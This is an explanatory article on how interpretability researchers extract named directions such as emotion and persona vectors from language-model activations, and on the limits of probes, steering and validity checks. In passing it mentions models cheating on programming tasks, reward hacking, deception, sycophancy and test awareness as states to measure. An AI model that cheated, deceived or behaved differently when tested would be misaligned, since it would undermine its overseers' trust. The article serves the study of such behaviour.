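# Measuring named internal states in language models: how the dimensions are extracted, tested and compared

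## What it means to name a direction in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which no programmer chose and which people can't interpret by looking at them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, compute *directions* in the space of these lists and give them names such as "desperate", "sycophantic" or "aware of being tested". They then use how far the model's activations lie along a direction to measure its internal state, roughly as psychologists use a questionnaire score to measure a person's anxiety.

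A developer who wants to know why a model cheated on a programming task would like evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Named directions could provide it, but a high score on a scale labeled "desperate" does not by itself establish that anything is desperate. Most of the difficulty lies in showing that the score reflects such a state.

### Activations, directions and readings

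The model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, by way of its *residual stream*: a running vector for each token, from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. After layer $l$ the vector for token $t$ is therefore a plain sum,

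$$h_t^{(l)} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{l} o_t^{(k)},$$

where $e_t$ is the vector the token started with and $o_t^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ added. An *activation* is this $h$: the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Small models use a few hundred numbers per token, large ones up to tens of thousands.

The attention mechanism in each layer moves information from the stream of one token into the stream of a later one, so the activation at a full stop, or at the colon just before a chatbot's answer, can carry information about everything that came earlier. Each measurement is therefore taken at a particular token. The word "shaking" in the middle of a sentence and the full stop at its end have different activations, so measurements at the two tokens may differ.

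Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single number in the list to mean anything alone. Researchers work with lengths and angles because rotation preserves them.

A *direction* is a vector $v$ in the same space. Two numbers express how an activation $h$ relates to it:

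$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The product $h \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. The projection is the distance that $h$ extends along $v$. The cosine, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the directions of $h$ and $v$ match. For $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the projection is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling the activation to $(6, 8)$ doubles the projection but leaves the cosine at 0.6, so the choice between them matters whenever one prompt produces longer activations than another. A named direction used as a scale is a *dimension*, and the projection or cosine it yields is a *reading*.

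A reading of zero has no fixed meaning, because a constant offset can shift the zero point of every feature, as Chris Olah notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Differences between readings are therefore usually safer to interpret than single values. Cosines between directions can also mislead. In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in such spaces. A cosine near zero between "afraid" and "angry" is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps fear and anger apart.

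### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should any direction correspond to a concept at all? The intuition goes back to word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" behaves like a direction for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers, turned this into a general picture. Every feature of the input has a direction $w_i$, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ with which its feature is present:

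$$h \approx \sum_i a_i w_i.$$

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a mountain: one activation can score high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" at once, and perhaps on "Matterhorn" as well. If the picture is right, and every $w_i$ has length 1, a projection recovers the strength of a feature along with some interference:

$$h \cdot w_i \approx a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i).$$

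The second term is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular. They cannot all be, because in the same picture the model stores far more features than it has dimensions. A reading on "afraid" may therefore include a small contribution from "height" or "night", because those directions point partly the same way.

This is the linear representation hypothesis, which makes several claims. Olah distinguishes the claim that each feature is a single line from the claim that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by vector addition and a more intense feature has a longer vector. He considers the second claim more fundamental. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) dispute the first in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, using the example of the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,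 rejects the second as well, at least as an assumption to build on.

Lee and colleagues have a different complaint. They count 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term, against two in 2022, and find that most rely on a version too loose to be wrong: *some* features are directions. Any counterexample can then count as one of the other features. Their remedy is to tie each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of texts. For texts $x$ from a collection $D$, with $y(x)$ the correct label for the feature, the feature is linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

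$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The definition requires that a linear formula predict the label from the activation with an average error $\ell$ no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the researcher sets. It covers only whether the information is in the activation. Lee and colleagues treat whether the model *uses* that information to produce its output as a separate claim that must be tested by intervention.

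Having to define a label $y(x)$ makes researchers decide what they are measuring. Names for mental states leave more room for confusion than "gender" does, but researchers have used even "gender" to mean different things. Lee and colleagues contrast a study of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" with another that looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses.

### Three things that "afraid" can denote

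A model might process the sentence "I finished my tea and watched the man on the ledge, who was shaking and could not make himself look down." The narrator is calm and the man is terrified, though the sentence contains no word for fear.

"Afraid" may denote the *concept* of fear in the text. The sentence is about a frightening situation, so a direction for the concept should give a high reading somewhere around "ledge" and "shaking". It would do the same for a newspaper report or an encyclopaedia entry on phobias, since nobody in particular needs to be afraid.

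The name may also denote fear *attributed to someone*. The man is afraid and the narrator is not, so the label depends on whose fear is at issue. That person or character is the *bearer* of the state. In a conversation with a chatbot, the possible bearers are the user, any people they discuss, and the Assistant, the character in whose voice the model answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They distinguish the current speaker's emotion from the other party's. They describe their main set of directions as "locally scoped", meaning that it follows whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text and does not stay with one character.

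"Afraid" may instead denote a *condition of the system* that changes how the system works. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, write that during an episode of fear a person's attention narrows towards the threat, decisions speed up, memory favours emotional material and the body prepares to act. They argue that these changes are part of the fear itself. A label on the sentence about the ledge could not capture such a condition, because the sentence describes the man and the narrator, not the model. A high reading on the word "shaking" would not be evidence of one either. One would have to look at what the model does next. If a user then asked the model to check a spreadsheet, and it did so hastily and overlooked options it would otherwise have considered, that would be some evidence of a condition.

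Researchers disagree about how much change a condition requires. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and caused by abstract representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross reply that any feature of the context influences what a model writes. They would call the directions semantic representations of emotion concepts, and would speak of emotion only if processing were reorganised. They argue in part that attention has no room to narrow, because each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure. But a fixed structure does not rule out narrowing, since the attention weights depend on the activations and change with every input. Researchers could measure whether the weights change in a way that resembles fear.

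The requirement that the episode last is also not clear-cut. Sofroniew and colleagues observe that a transformer can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so a state could recur at every step without a constantly active signal. They add that when a model works by playing a character, its representations of characters' emotions matter beyond storytelling. If the model treats the Assistant as desperate, the Assistant may act differently, and the attributed desperation is then closer to a condition of the system itself.

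"The model is in state X" can be true in any of the three senses above without settling whether the model feels anything. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sorts these questions by the evidence that bears on them, and notes that interventions on a model can show a state's causal role but cannot establish subjective feeling.

### From a reading to a state

Unlike many measurements, a measurement of fear in a language model cannot be checked against the thing itself. Zare makes this point using four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for attributing beliefs to such models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because emotions are not right or wrong about facts. The closest substitute is whether the emotion suits the situation, which is a value judgement.

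Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, and they distinguish a measure's reliability from its validity. *Reliability* is how well a measure agrees with itself, for instance when the same people take a test twice or take two versions of it. *Validity* is whether it measures what its name claims. A fear scale that counted exclamation marks would be perfectly reliable but nearly useless as a measure of fear. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered the case where there is no adequate criterion to check a test against. They called the postulated attribute, such as anxiety, a construct, and asked what could justify reading a test score as a measure of it.

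Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure something like academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with how tense other students judge the person to be, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. The same reasoning applies to a dimension in a language model. If its readings predict cheating, it is a useful warning sign whatever it is called, but calling it "desperate" requires further evidence.

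On this view, a construct gets its meaning from the network of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observations. People who assume different networks will disagree about the same evidence. If one psychologist reserves "aggressive" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a result that validates a test of aggression for the second can discredit it for the first. The dispute over functional emotions is partly a disagreement about which network to assume.

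Applied to directions in a model, the argument from "this reading is high" to "the model is in state X" needs the following premises:

1. A second extraction finds the same dimension.
2. The direction follows the concept and not surface features of the text.
3. It is distinct from nearby states, and it belongs to the bearer claimed.
4. The model uses it.
5. Independent measures agree.
6. A reading means the same in all the conditions compared.

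Researchers compute a direction from *extraction material*, a set of labelled texts or prompts. They can test its reliability by computing a second direction from other texts with the same label. If the two directions rank situations differently, the first may be an *artefact*, a product of the method or of the particular texts used to compute it. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both sets of texts can share a flaw.

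One such flaw is a difference in vocabulary between the labelled groups, which can produce a direction that responds only to emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares such a direction to a depression screening that detects only the patients who say "I am depressed". Such a direction would miss the sentence about the ledge. A direction can also pick up differences in sentence length, punctuation or genre between the groups.

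Even a direction that tracks meaning may track a different concept from the one it is named after. Fear, surprise, urgency and unpleasantness tend to occur together, so a direction built from frightening stories picks up some of each. A reading that rises just as much when the text describes a frightened man on a ledge also cannot support the claim that the *Assistant* is afraid.

The premise about use distinguishes information that affects the model's output from information that is merely present in its activations. Researchers test it by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or by *ablation*, which means removing the part of the activations that lies along the direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some changes to an activation leave the output the same. If $n$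 is such a change, then $v + n$ steers exactly as $v$ does. But the two directions' readings of the same text, $h \cdot (v + n)$ and $h \cdot v$, can differ, so steering alone cannot establish which direction should have the name.

Independent measures might be the model's behaviour, its answers to questions about itself, or a different type of readout. Their independence makes them stronger evidence. Cronbach and Meehl argued that successful predictions about very different things support a construct more than the same number about similar things, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

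The last premise concerns comparison. Most interesting claims are comparisons, such as that the model is more desperate under a deadline or less cheerful after training. A *framing*, the wording or setting around an otherwise identical task, can change a reading simply because it puts different words into the text. Cronbach and Meehl mention psychological tests whose scores change when the instructions switch from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer", and they treat such shifts as a limit on what a score can show about the person. Training may also change the scale, because the direction that represented fear before a stage of training may not be quite the one that represents it afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues state that they assume their directions keep their meaning when they compare the model before and after its later training. The same worry applies to each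 dimension in a *profile*, the set of readings on several dimensions for one condition.

Some claims need fewer premises than others. The claim that a passage concerns fear doesn't require showing that the fear belongs to anyone or that the model uses the direction, while "the Assistant was more afraid in this conversation than in that one" requires every premise on the list. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and doubted that a single coefficient could usually express how valid a measure is. They held that a failed prediction could reflect a problem with the measure, the theory of the construct, or the design of the experiment. For anxiety in people, a century of research helps to decide among these explanations. The theory is much less developed for language models, so a failed prediction about a "desperate" dimension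 often leaves unclear whether the direction is a bad measure or desperation in a model works differently from what the researchers expected.

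## How a direction is computed from labelled text

Researchers compute most named directions as a *difference of means*. They run the model over texts that contain a concept and texts that do not, average the activations on each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Published methods differ in who writes the texts, what the concept is contrasted with, and what is done to the vector afterwards, and each of these choices changes what a reading means.

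### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues combined 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", with 100 story topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a neighbour wanting to install a fence. For every combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, which made 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one "nervous" story, a player waiting outside a coach's office has memorised every trophy in the display case. Each story's label is the emotion named in its prompt. The researchers checked the labels by reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions.

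The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics. Subject matter such as fences and eviction notices therefore contributes about equally to each emotion's average, and the subtraction removes most of its influence.

The researchers then ran the model over the stories and recorded its activations. They skipped the opening of each story, because the emotion may not be apparent until about the 50th token. For a story $s$ with $T_s$ tokens, and for the set $S_e$ of stories about emotion $e$, the calculation at one layer is

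$$\bar h_s = \frac{1}{T_s - 49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s} h_{s,t}, \qquad m_e = \frac{1}{1200}\sum_{s \in S_e} \bar h_s, \qquad v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}.$$

Here $\bar h_s$ is the average activation over one story, $m_e$ is the average over all stories about the emotion, and $v_e$ is $m_e$ minus its mean over all 171 emotions. The vector for "calm" therefore captures how calm stories differ from the average emotional story, not from text without emotion. Anything that all emotional stories share cancels out.

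The last step removes variation that has nothing to do with emotion. The researchers had noticed that readings sometimes moved for unrelated reasons. They generated a set of neutral dialogues about code, facts, office work and practical tasks, with a prompt that ruled out any feeling and even pleasantries such as "Great question!". They then computed the *principal components* of the activations on these dialogues. These are perpendicular directions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of length 1, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along $p_j$, the cleaned vector is

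$$v_e^{\text{clean}} = v_e - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_e \cdot p_j)\, p_j, \qquad \text{with the smallest } k \text{ such that } \frac{\sum_{j \le k} \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \ge 0.5.$$

*Neutral-text cleanup* removes from the emotion vector everything that lies along the components accounting for half of the variance on neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced some of the fluctuation in readings from one token to the next, but their qualitative findings also held without it.

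### What cleanup can cost

An invented example shows how much the last step can change the result. Suppose each activation has only three numbers, there are three emotions, and the neutral texts vary along a single component, $(0, 0, 1)$. The mean over the three emotions is $(1, 2, 2)$.

| Emotion | Class mean | After subtracting the overall mean | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | (2, 1, 0) | (1, −1, −2) | (1, −1, 0) |
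| angry | (0, 3, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| sad | (1, 2, 5) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |

The vectors for calm and angry are perpendicular before cleanup, since their dot product is $-1 - 1 + 2 = 0$, and exact opposites afterwards. The vector for sadness becomes zero, because sadness differed from the other emotions only in the third number.

Readings change too. Take a new activation, $(3, 1, 4)$. Subtracting the overall mean gives $(2, -1, 2)$, and its reading on calm is

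$$\frac{2 + 1 - 4}{\sqrt 6} \approx -0.41 \ \text{ before cleanup}, \qquad \frac{2 + 1 + 0}{\sqrt 2} \approx +2.12 \ \text{ after it.}$$

The same activation has a reading of +2.00 on "sad" before cleanup and no reading afterwards. Taking the highest reading as the model's state would give "sad" with the raw vectors and "calm" with the cleaned ones.

We can't tell from the arithmetic which answer is right, because cleanup removes whatever directions neutral texts vary along, whether or not emotions also vary along them. If the third number tracks something like formality, the raw vectors contained an artefact and cleanup corrected it. If it tracks low energy, which can vary between neutral texts as well as between emotions, cleanup removed part of what "sad" means.

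The danger is smaller in practice than in the example. Subtracting the overall mean makes the vectors add up to zero, so once cleanup had removed sadness, calm and angry had to be opposites. With 171 emotions this constraint is slight. If all the vectors were equally long, the average cosine between them would be −1/170. Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, so cleanup is unlikely to erase an emotion completely. It can still shift the angle between two emotions or the reading of a particular passage, so any single number may be affected even though the qualitative findings survived. Cleanup can also miss confounds. The neutral texts were dialogues and the emotional texts were stories, so a feature of storytelling that never varies in dialogues would stay in the vectors.

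### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a different procedure, which extracts the direction for a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic" from the model's own answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and adapts it to models that have not yet learned to follow instructions.

The researcher writes one set of instructions that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it, for example by asking the model to be harmless. The model answers the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues follow the original protocol in crossing 20 questions with five phrasings of the eliciting instruction, which gives 100 responses per trait. A second language model then scores each response from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended behaviour and for whether it is coherent. Only responses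 above a threshold on both scores count. For each of these, the researchers average the activations over the tokens of the response, and the persona vector for trait $\tau$ is

$$v_\tau = \bar h_\tau^{+} - \bar h_\tau^{-},$$

the mean over responses that show the trait minus the mean over responses that show its opposite.

In the original version, the instruction goes into the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. Models that have only been pretrained do not reliably follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character named Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet.

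A persona vector is closer to the model's own behavior than a vector built from stories about other people, because the activations come from text the model is producing. However, the instruction is still in the context while the model answers, and attention can carry information about it into every token of the response, so the difference of means may partly represent having been told to be evil. The method also cannot extract a trait that the model cannot or will not display. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could build no vectors from OLMo-3-7B checkpoints saved before about 0.22% of pretraining, because the outputs were incoherent or did not show the trait. They note that a direction might already exist at that stage even if their procedure cannot find it.

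### Other ways to find a direction

A *logistic-regression probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. It needs the same two sets of texts as a difference of means, but it looks for the weights $w$ that best predict the label. With $y_i = 1$ for activations from texts with the concept and $y_i = 0$ for the rest, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(h_i \cdot w) + (1 - y_i)\log\big(1 - \sigma(h_i \cdot w)\big)\Big],$$

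where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as a probability.

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. In another invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first is the strength of the concept plus some noise, $s + n$, and the second is the same noise, $n$. The concept changes only the first number, so the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$ and gives a reading of $s + n$. A good probe points along $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number cancels the noise and leaves $s$. The probe detects the concept better, but adding its direction to an activation would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept.

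This example is also a best case for cleanup. On neutral texts, where $s$ stays constant, activations vary only along $(1, 1)$. Removing that component from $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, which is the probe's direction.

A probe can pick up any regularity in its training texts, including accidental ones. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, using dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On dialogues held back from training, accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, against a chance level of about 7%. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues.

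Principal components, the tool behind neutral-text cleanup, can also supply the direction itself. The simplest version takes only texts with the concept and finds the direction along which their activations vary most. *Linear artificial tomography*, a method from 2023, applies the same idea to differences between activations. It forms pairs $(h_i, h_i')$, scales each difference to length 1, and finds

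$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i (\delta_i \cdot w)^2, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{h_i - h_i'}{\lVert h_i - h_i' \rVert}.$$

Principal component analysis works well on paired texts if the concept is the largest difference between the members of each pair. If they differ more in length or topic, the resulting direction will represent that instead. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so researchers still need some labels to determine which end of the direction means more of the concept.

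*Sparse autoencoders* need no labels during training. They are networks that re-describe each activation $x$ as a combination of a few items from a very long list of learned features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two halves of the network and the quantity it minimises as

$$z = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0.$$

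In this formula $\sigma$ sets every feature below a learned threshold to zero. The first term of $\mathcal L$ penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second counts the active features. The list of features is much longer than the activation; the autoencoders in their main comparison had about 131,000 features. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it, in $W_{\text{enc}}$, and another for rebuilding the activation, in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer the rebuilding weights as the representation of a concept because, as the noise example illustrates, weights that detect something well can also reflect what must be cancelled to detect it. A language model usually names the features afterwards by describing what the texts that activate each one have in common. A researcher looking for "desperate" may not find it among them.

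The remaining family fits a direction by gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model itself. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) separate such *learning-based* vectors from those that researchers compute by analysing activations. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts the vector to lower a loss on some task. A *supervised steering vector*, for instance, is the $w$ that makes a set of example responses most probable when one adds it to the activation of every token:

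$$\max_w \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\; h \leftarrow h + w\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example response. The labels are the responses themselves. The objective scores $w$ by its effect on the output, whether or not the model ever uses $w$ on its own.

### How the methods rank

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these methods on the same 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. It used two models from Google's Gemma 2 family and two layers in each. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen new text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of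 the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low.

Their table includes their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector for both detection and steering. For comparison, it also includes two methods that use no direction: prompting a language model and using a classifier that only counts words. The figures are averages over both models and all layers.

| Method | Labels it needs | Detection | Steering |
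|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic-regression probe | texts with and without the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | texts with and without the concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | example responses with the concept | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | almost none | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component | texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
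| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | none in training | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | texts with and without the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | none | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | texts with and without the concept | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference of means, the probe and ReFT-r1 show no statistically significant difference in detection. The difference of means is the simplest of the three and needs no training, so it is a reasonable default for taking readings. Using labelled texts to choose an autoencoder feature raised the autoencoder's score from 0.695 to 0.917.

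The high scores call for caution because the word-count classifier, which had no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914. This suggests that many of the test texts could be identified by their vocabulary. Wu and colleagues included difficult negative examples, such as texts using a related word in another sense. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a method could score well partly by distinguishing the two models' writing. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed towards individual words. The ranking of methods may therefore not hold for concepts such as "desperate" or "aware of being tested".

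The methods ranked differently when used for steering. The probe fell to near the bottom, as one would expect if its direction includes weights that only cancel noise. The supervised steering vector came last, even though it was fitted to produce the concept. ReFT-r1 did best among the vectors but much worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the low score for autoencoders. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and sports, used the posts' tags as labels, and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. When they tuned the steering strength for each feature, the selected features scored below prompting but close to LoRA, a common finetuning method that scored about 0.6 in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of concepts, because the procedure kept only the 50 or so best-matching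 pairs of tag and feature in each case. The results show that some autoencoder features work well for steering a model towards their topics, but a researcher who starts with a particular mental state in mind may still not find a feature for it.

All of these methods describe a concept by a single line through the activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space into up to 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions $W_k$ along which its activations vary, so an activation is approximately $\mu_k + W_k z$, where $z$ gives its position along those directions. An emotion then occupies several neighbouring regions. In most of the settings tested, moving activations towards a region's centre steered the model better than using autoencoder features. Measurement is less simple, however, because a position within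 a group of regions is not a single number.

### Layer, token and contrast

Researchers also have to choose which layer of the model to apply the method to. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used one about two-thirds of the way through. The choice affects the reading. In one of their examples, a user says their marriage has been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. During the party description, the reading for "happy" is almost the same in both versions at early layers but still differs at late layers. Early layers are thus closer to the emotional tone of the current words, and later layers to the tone of the situation and the coming reply.

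Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how far directions turn between layers. He computed differences of means for 17 concepts in 29 models and compared each direction at the start and end of the main stretch of layers where the two sets of texts separate. The average cosine was 0.285. Estimation error cannot explain this, since he estimates that noise alone would give a cosine of 0.970. A vector computed at one layer may therefore measure the same concept poorly at another.

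Sofroniew and colleagues found that the structure of their emotion vectors was stable from the early-middle layers onwards. The vectors themselves can still change from layer to layer, because the study compared the angles between emotions at each layer, and those angles stay the same if all the vectors rotate together.

Henry's results also favour later layers for detection, because of their depth rather than, as he first proposed, because the direction has settled by then. Directions taken after the turning had ended beat directions taken at the point of greatest separation in 341 of 493 cases. But they beat directions from other layers at a similar depth in only 263 of 493 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

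The direction also depends on which tokens are used. Henry used only the last token of each text, whereas the story method averages over most of a story and the persona method over a whole response. Averaging reduces the influence of single words, but it also dilutes a state that shows up in only a few places. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors responded most strongly to the parts of a story where the emotion is expressed or can be inferred. Researchers must also choose tokens when they take readings. In a test with eight prompts, readings at the colon just before the Assistant's answer correlated 0.87 with readings on the answer, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

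The contrast class, which is whatever the concept is compared with, has the most direct effect on what the name means. In the invented example with three emotions, one could contrast calm with a single other emotion instead of with the overall mean, and place zero halfway between the two class means. The activation $(3, 1, 4)$ then reads +0.83 on a scale from angry to calm, which is on the calm side, and −1.06 on a scale from sad to calm, which is on the sad side. Both readings are correct, even though both scales have "calm" at the top.

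### From 171 emotions to 1,036 pairs of opposites

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, object to contrasting each emotion with the mean of all the others. They argue that most emotion words are negative, so a vector for "calm" computed this way largely measures pleasant against unpleasant, and it changes whenever someone adds words to the list. They add that stories written independently for each emotion can differ in topic, style and plot, and they consider neutral-text cleanup a partial remedy for these differences.

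They solve this by pairing every concept with a named opposite, such as calm with anxious, and measuring the pair. A person writes a sentence or two explaining the contrast. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the explanation is that one agent works towards the intended objective while another finds ways to get the credit without achieving it. A language model then invents a setting and writes two stories from it, one for each side, with the same characters and course of events. The vector is the difference between the two means, which again leave out the first 50 tokens of each story.

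The method extends easily to more pairs because each pair is independent of the others. Scherbakov and colleagues covered 1,036 pairs, including honesty and deception, several kinds of sycophancy, and personality traits. For each side of each pair, they had two models each write stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten settings for each combination of language and genre. This produced 1,000 stories per side and 2,072,000 in total, at a cost of about $500. They then extracted the vectors from six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Because other, larger models wrote the stories, this method, unlike the persona method, does not depend on the studied model's ability to act out a trait.

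They also measured how many stories are needed to compute a direction. With eight stories per side, a vector already separated new stories well, with typical detection scores between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors computed from different sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories per side, and exceeded 0.99 with 500. Good detection therefore doesn't show that the direction has been estimated precisely. A persona vector is computed from 100 responses, fewer after filtering, so its direction may also depend noticeably on which responses were sampled, though responses and stories may behave differently.

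Outside the stories, Scherbakov and colleagues used the vectors to search samples of 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for examples of each concept. In every model, a judge model accepted at least one passage as a clear example for each of the 1,036 vectors, and 16 or more for nearly all of them. This is a lenient test, since the judge saw only the 128 highest-ranking candidates for each side of a pair. It shows that the highest-ranking passages often contain the concept, but it does not measure how many examples the vector missed.

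Some pairs need far more stories than others to converge. Truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralisation (in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal) were among the slowest 5% in every model in that comparison. Pairs converged more slowly when the stories for the two sides used similar words. The slower pairs may involve subtler concepts, or the faster pairs may be stable partly because the stories for their two sides use different vocabulary.

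## Whether a second extraction finds the same dimension

Adding more stories of the same sort eventually stops changing a direction. The direction may still change when someone else writes the stories, when the activations come from another layer, or when another model processes the texts. Whether the second extraction has found "the same dimension" depends on what has to repeat. It could be the direction itself, or the pattern of similarities among many directions, such as "afraid" lying close to "nervous" and far from "calm". It could also be the ordering of texts, so that the passages with the highest readings on one direction also have the highest readings on the other.

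### Direction, geometry and ordering

The cosine between a dimension's vectors from the two extractions tests whether its direction repeats. The pattern of similarities among different dimensions' vectors, or *geometry*, can repeat even when the directions do not, because rotating all the vectors together does not change the angles between them.

Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues to extract two vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotions, one for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other party's. The two vectors for an emotion were nearly perpendicular, yet the similarities among the 171 emotions formed almost the same pattern in both sets.

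The ordering of texts depends on how the activations vary from text to text. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between readings on $v$ and readings on $v'$ is

$$r = \frac{v^\top \Sigma\, v'}{\sqrt{(v^\top \Sigma\, v)\,(v'^\top \Sigma\, v')}}.$$

This equals the cosine only if the texts' activations vary equally in every direction. In an invented example, each activation has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1.

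| $v$ | $v'$ | Cosine | Correlation of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.80 | +0.83 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | +0.98 | 0.00 |

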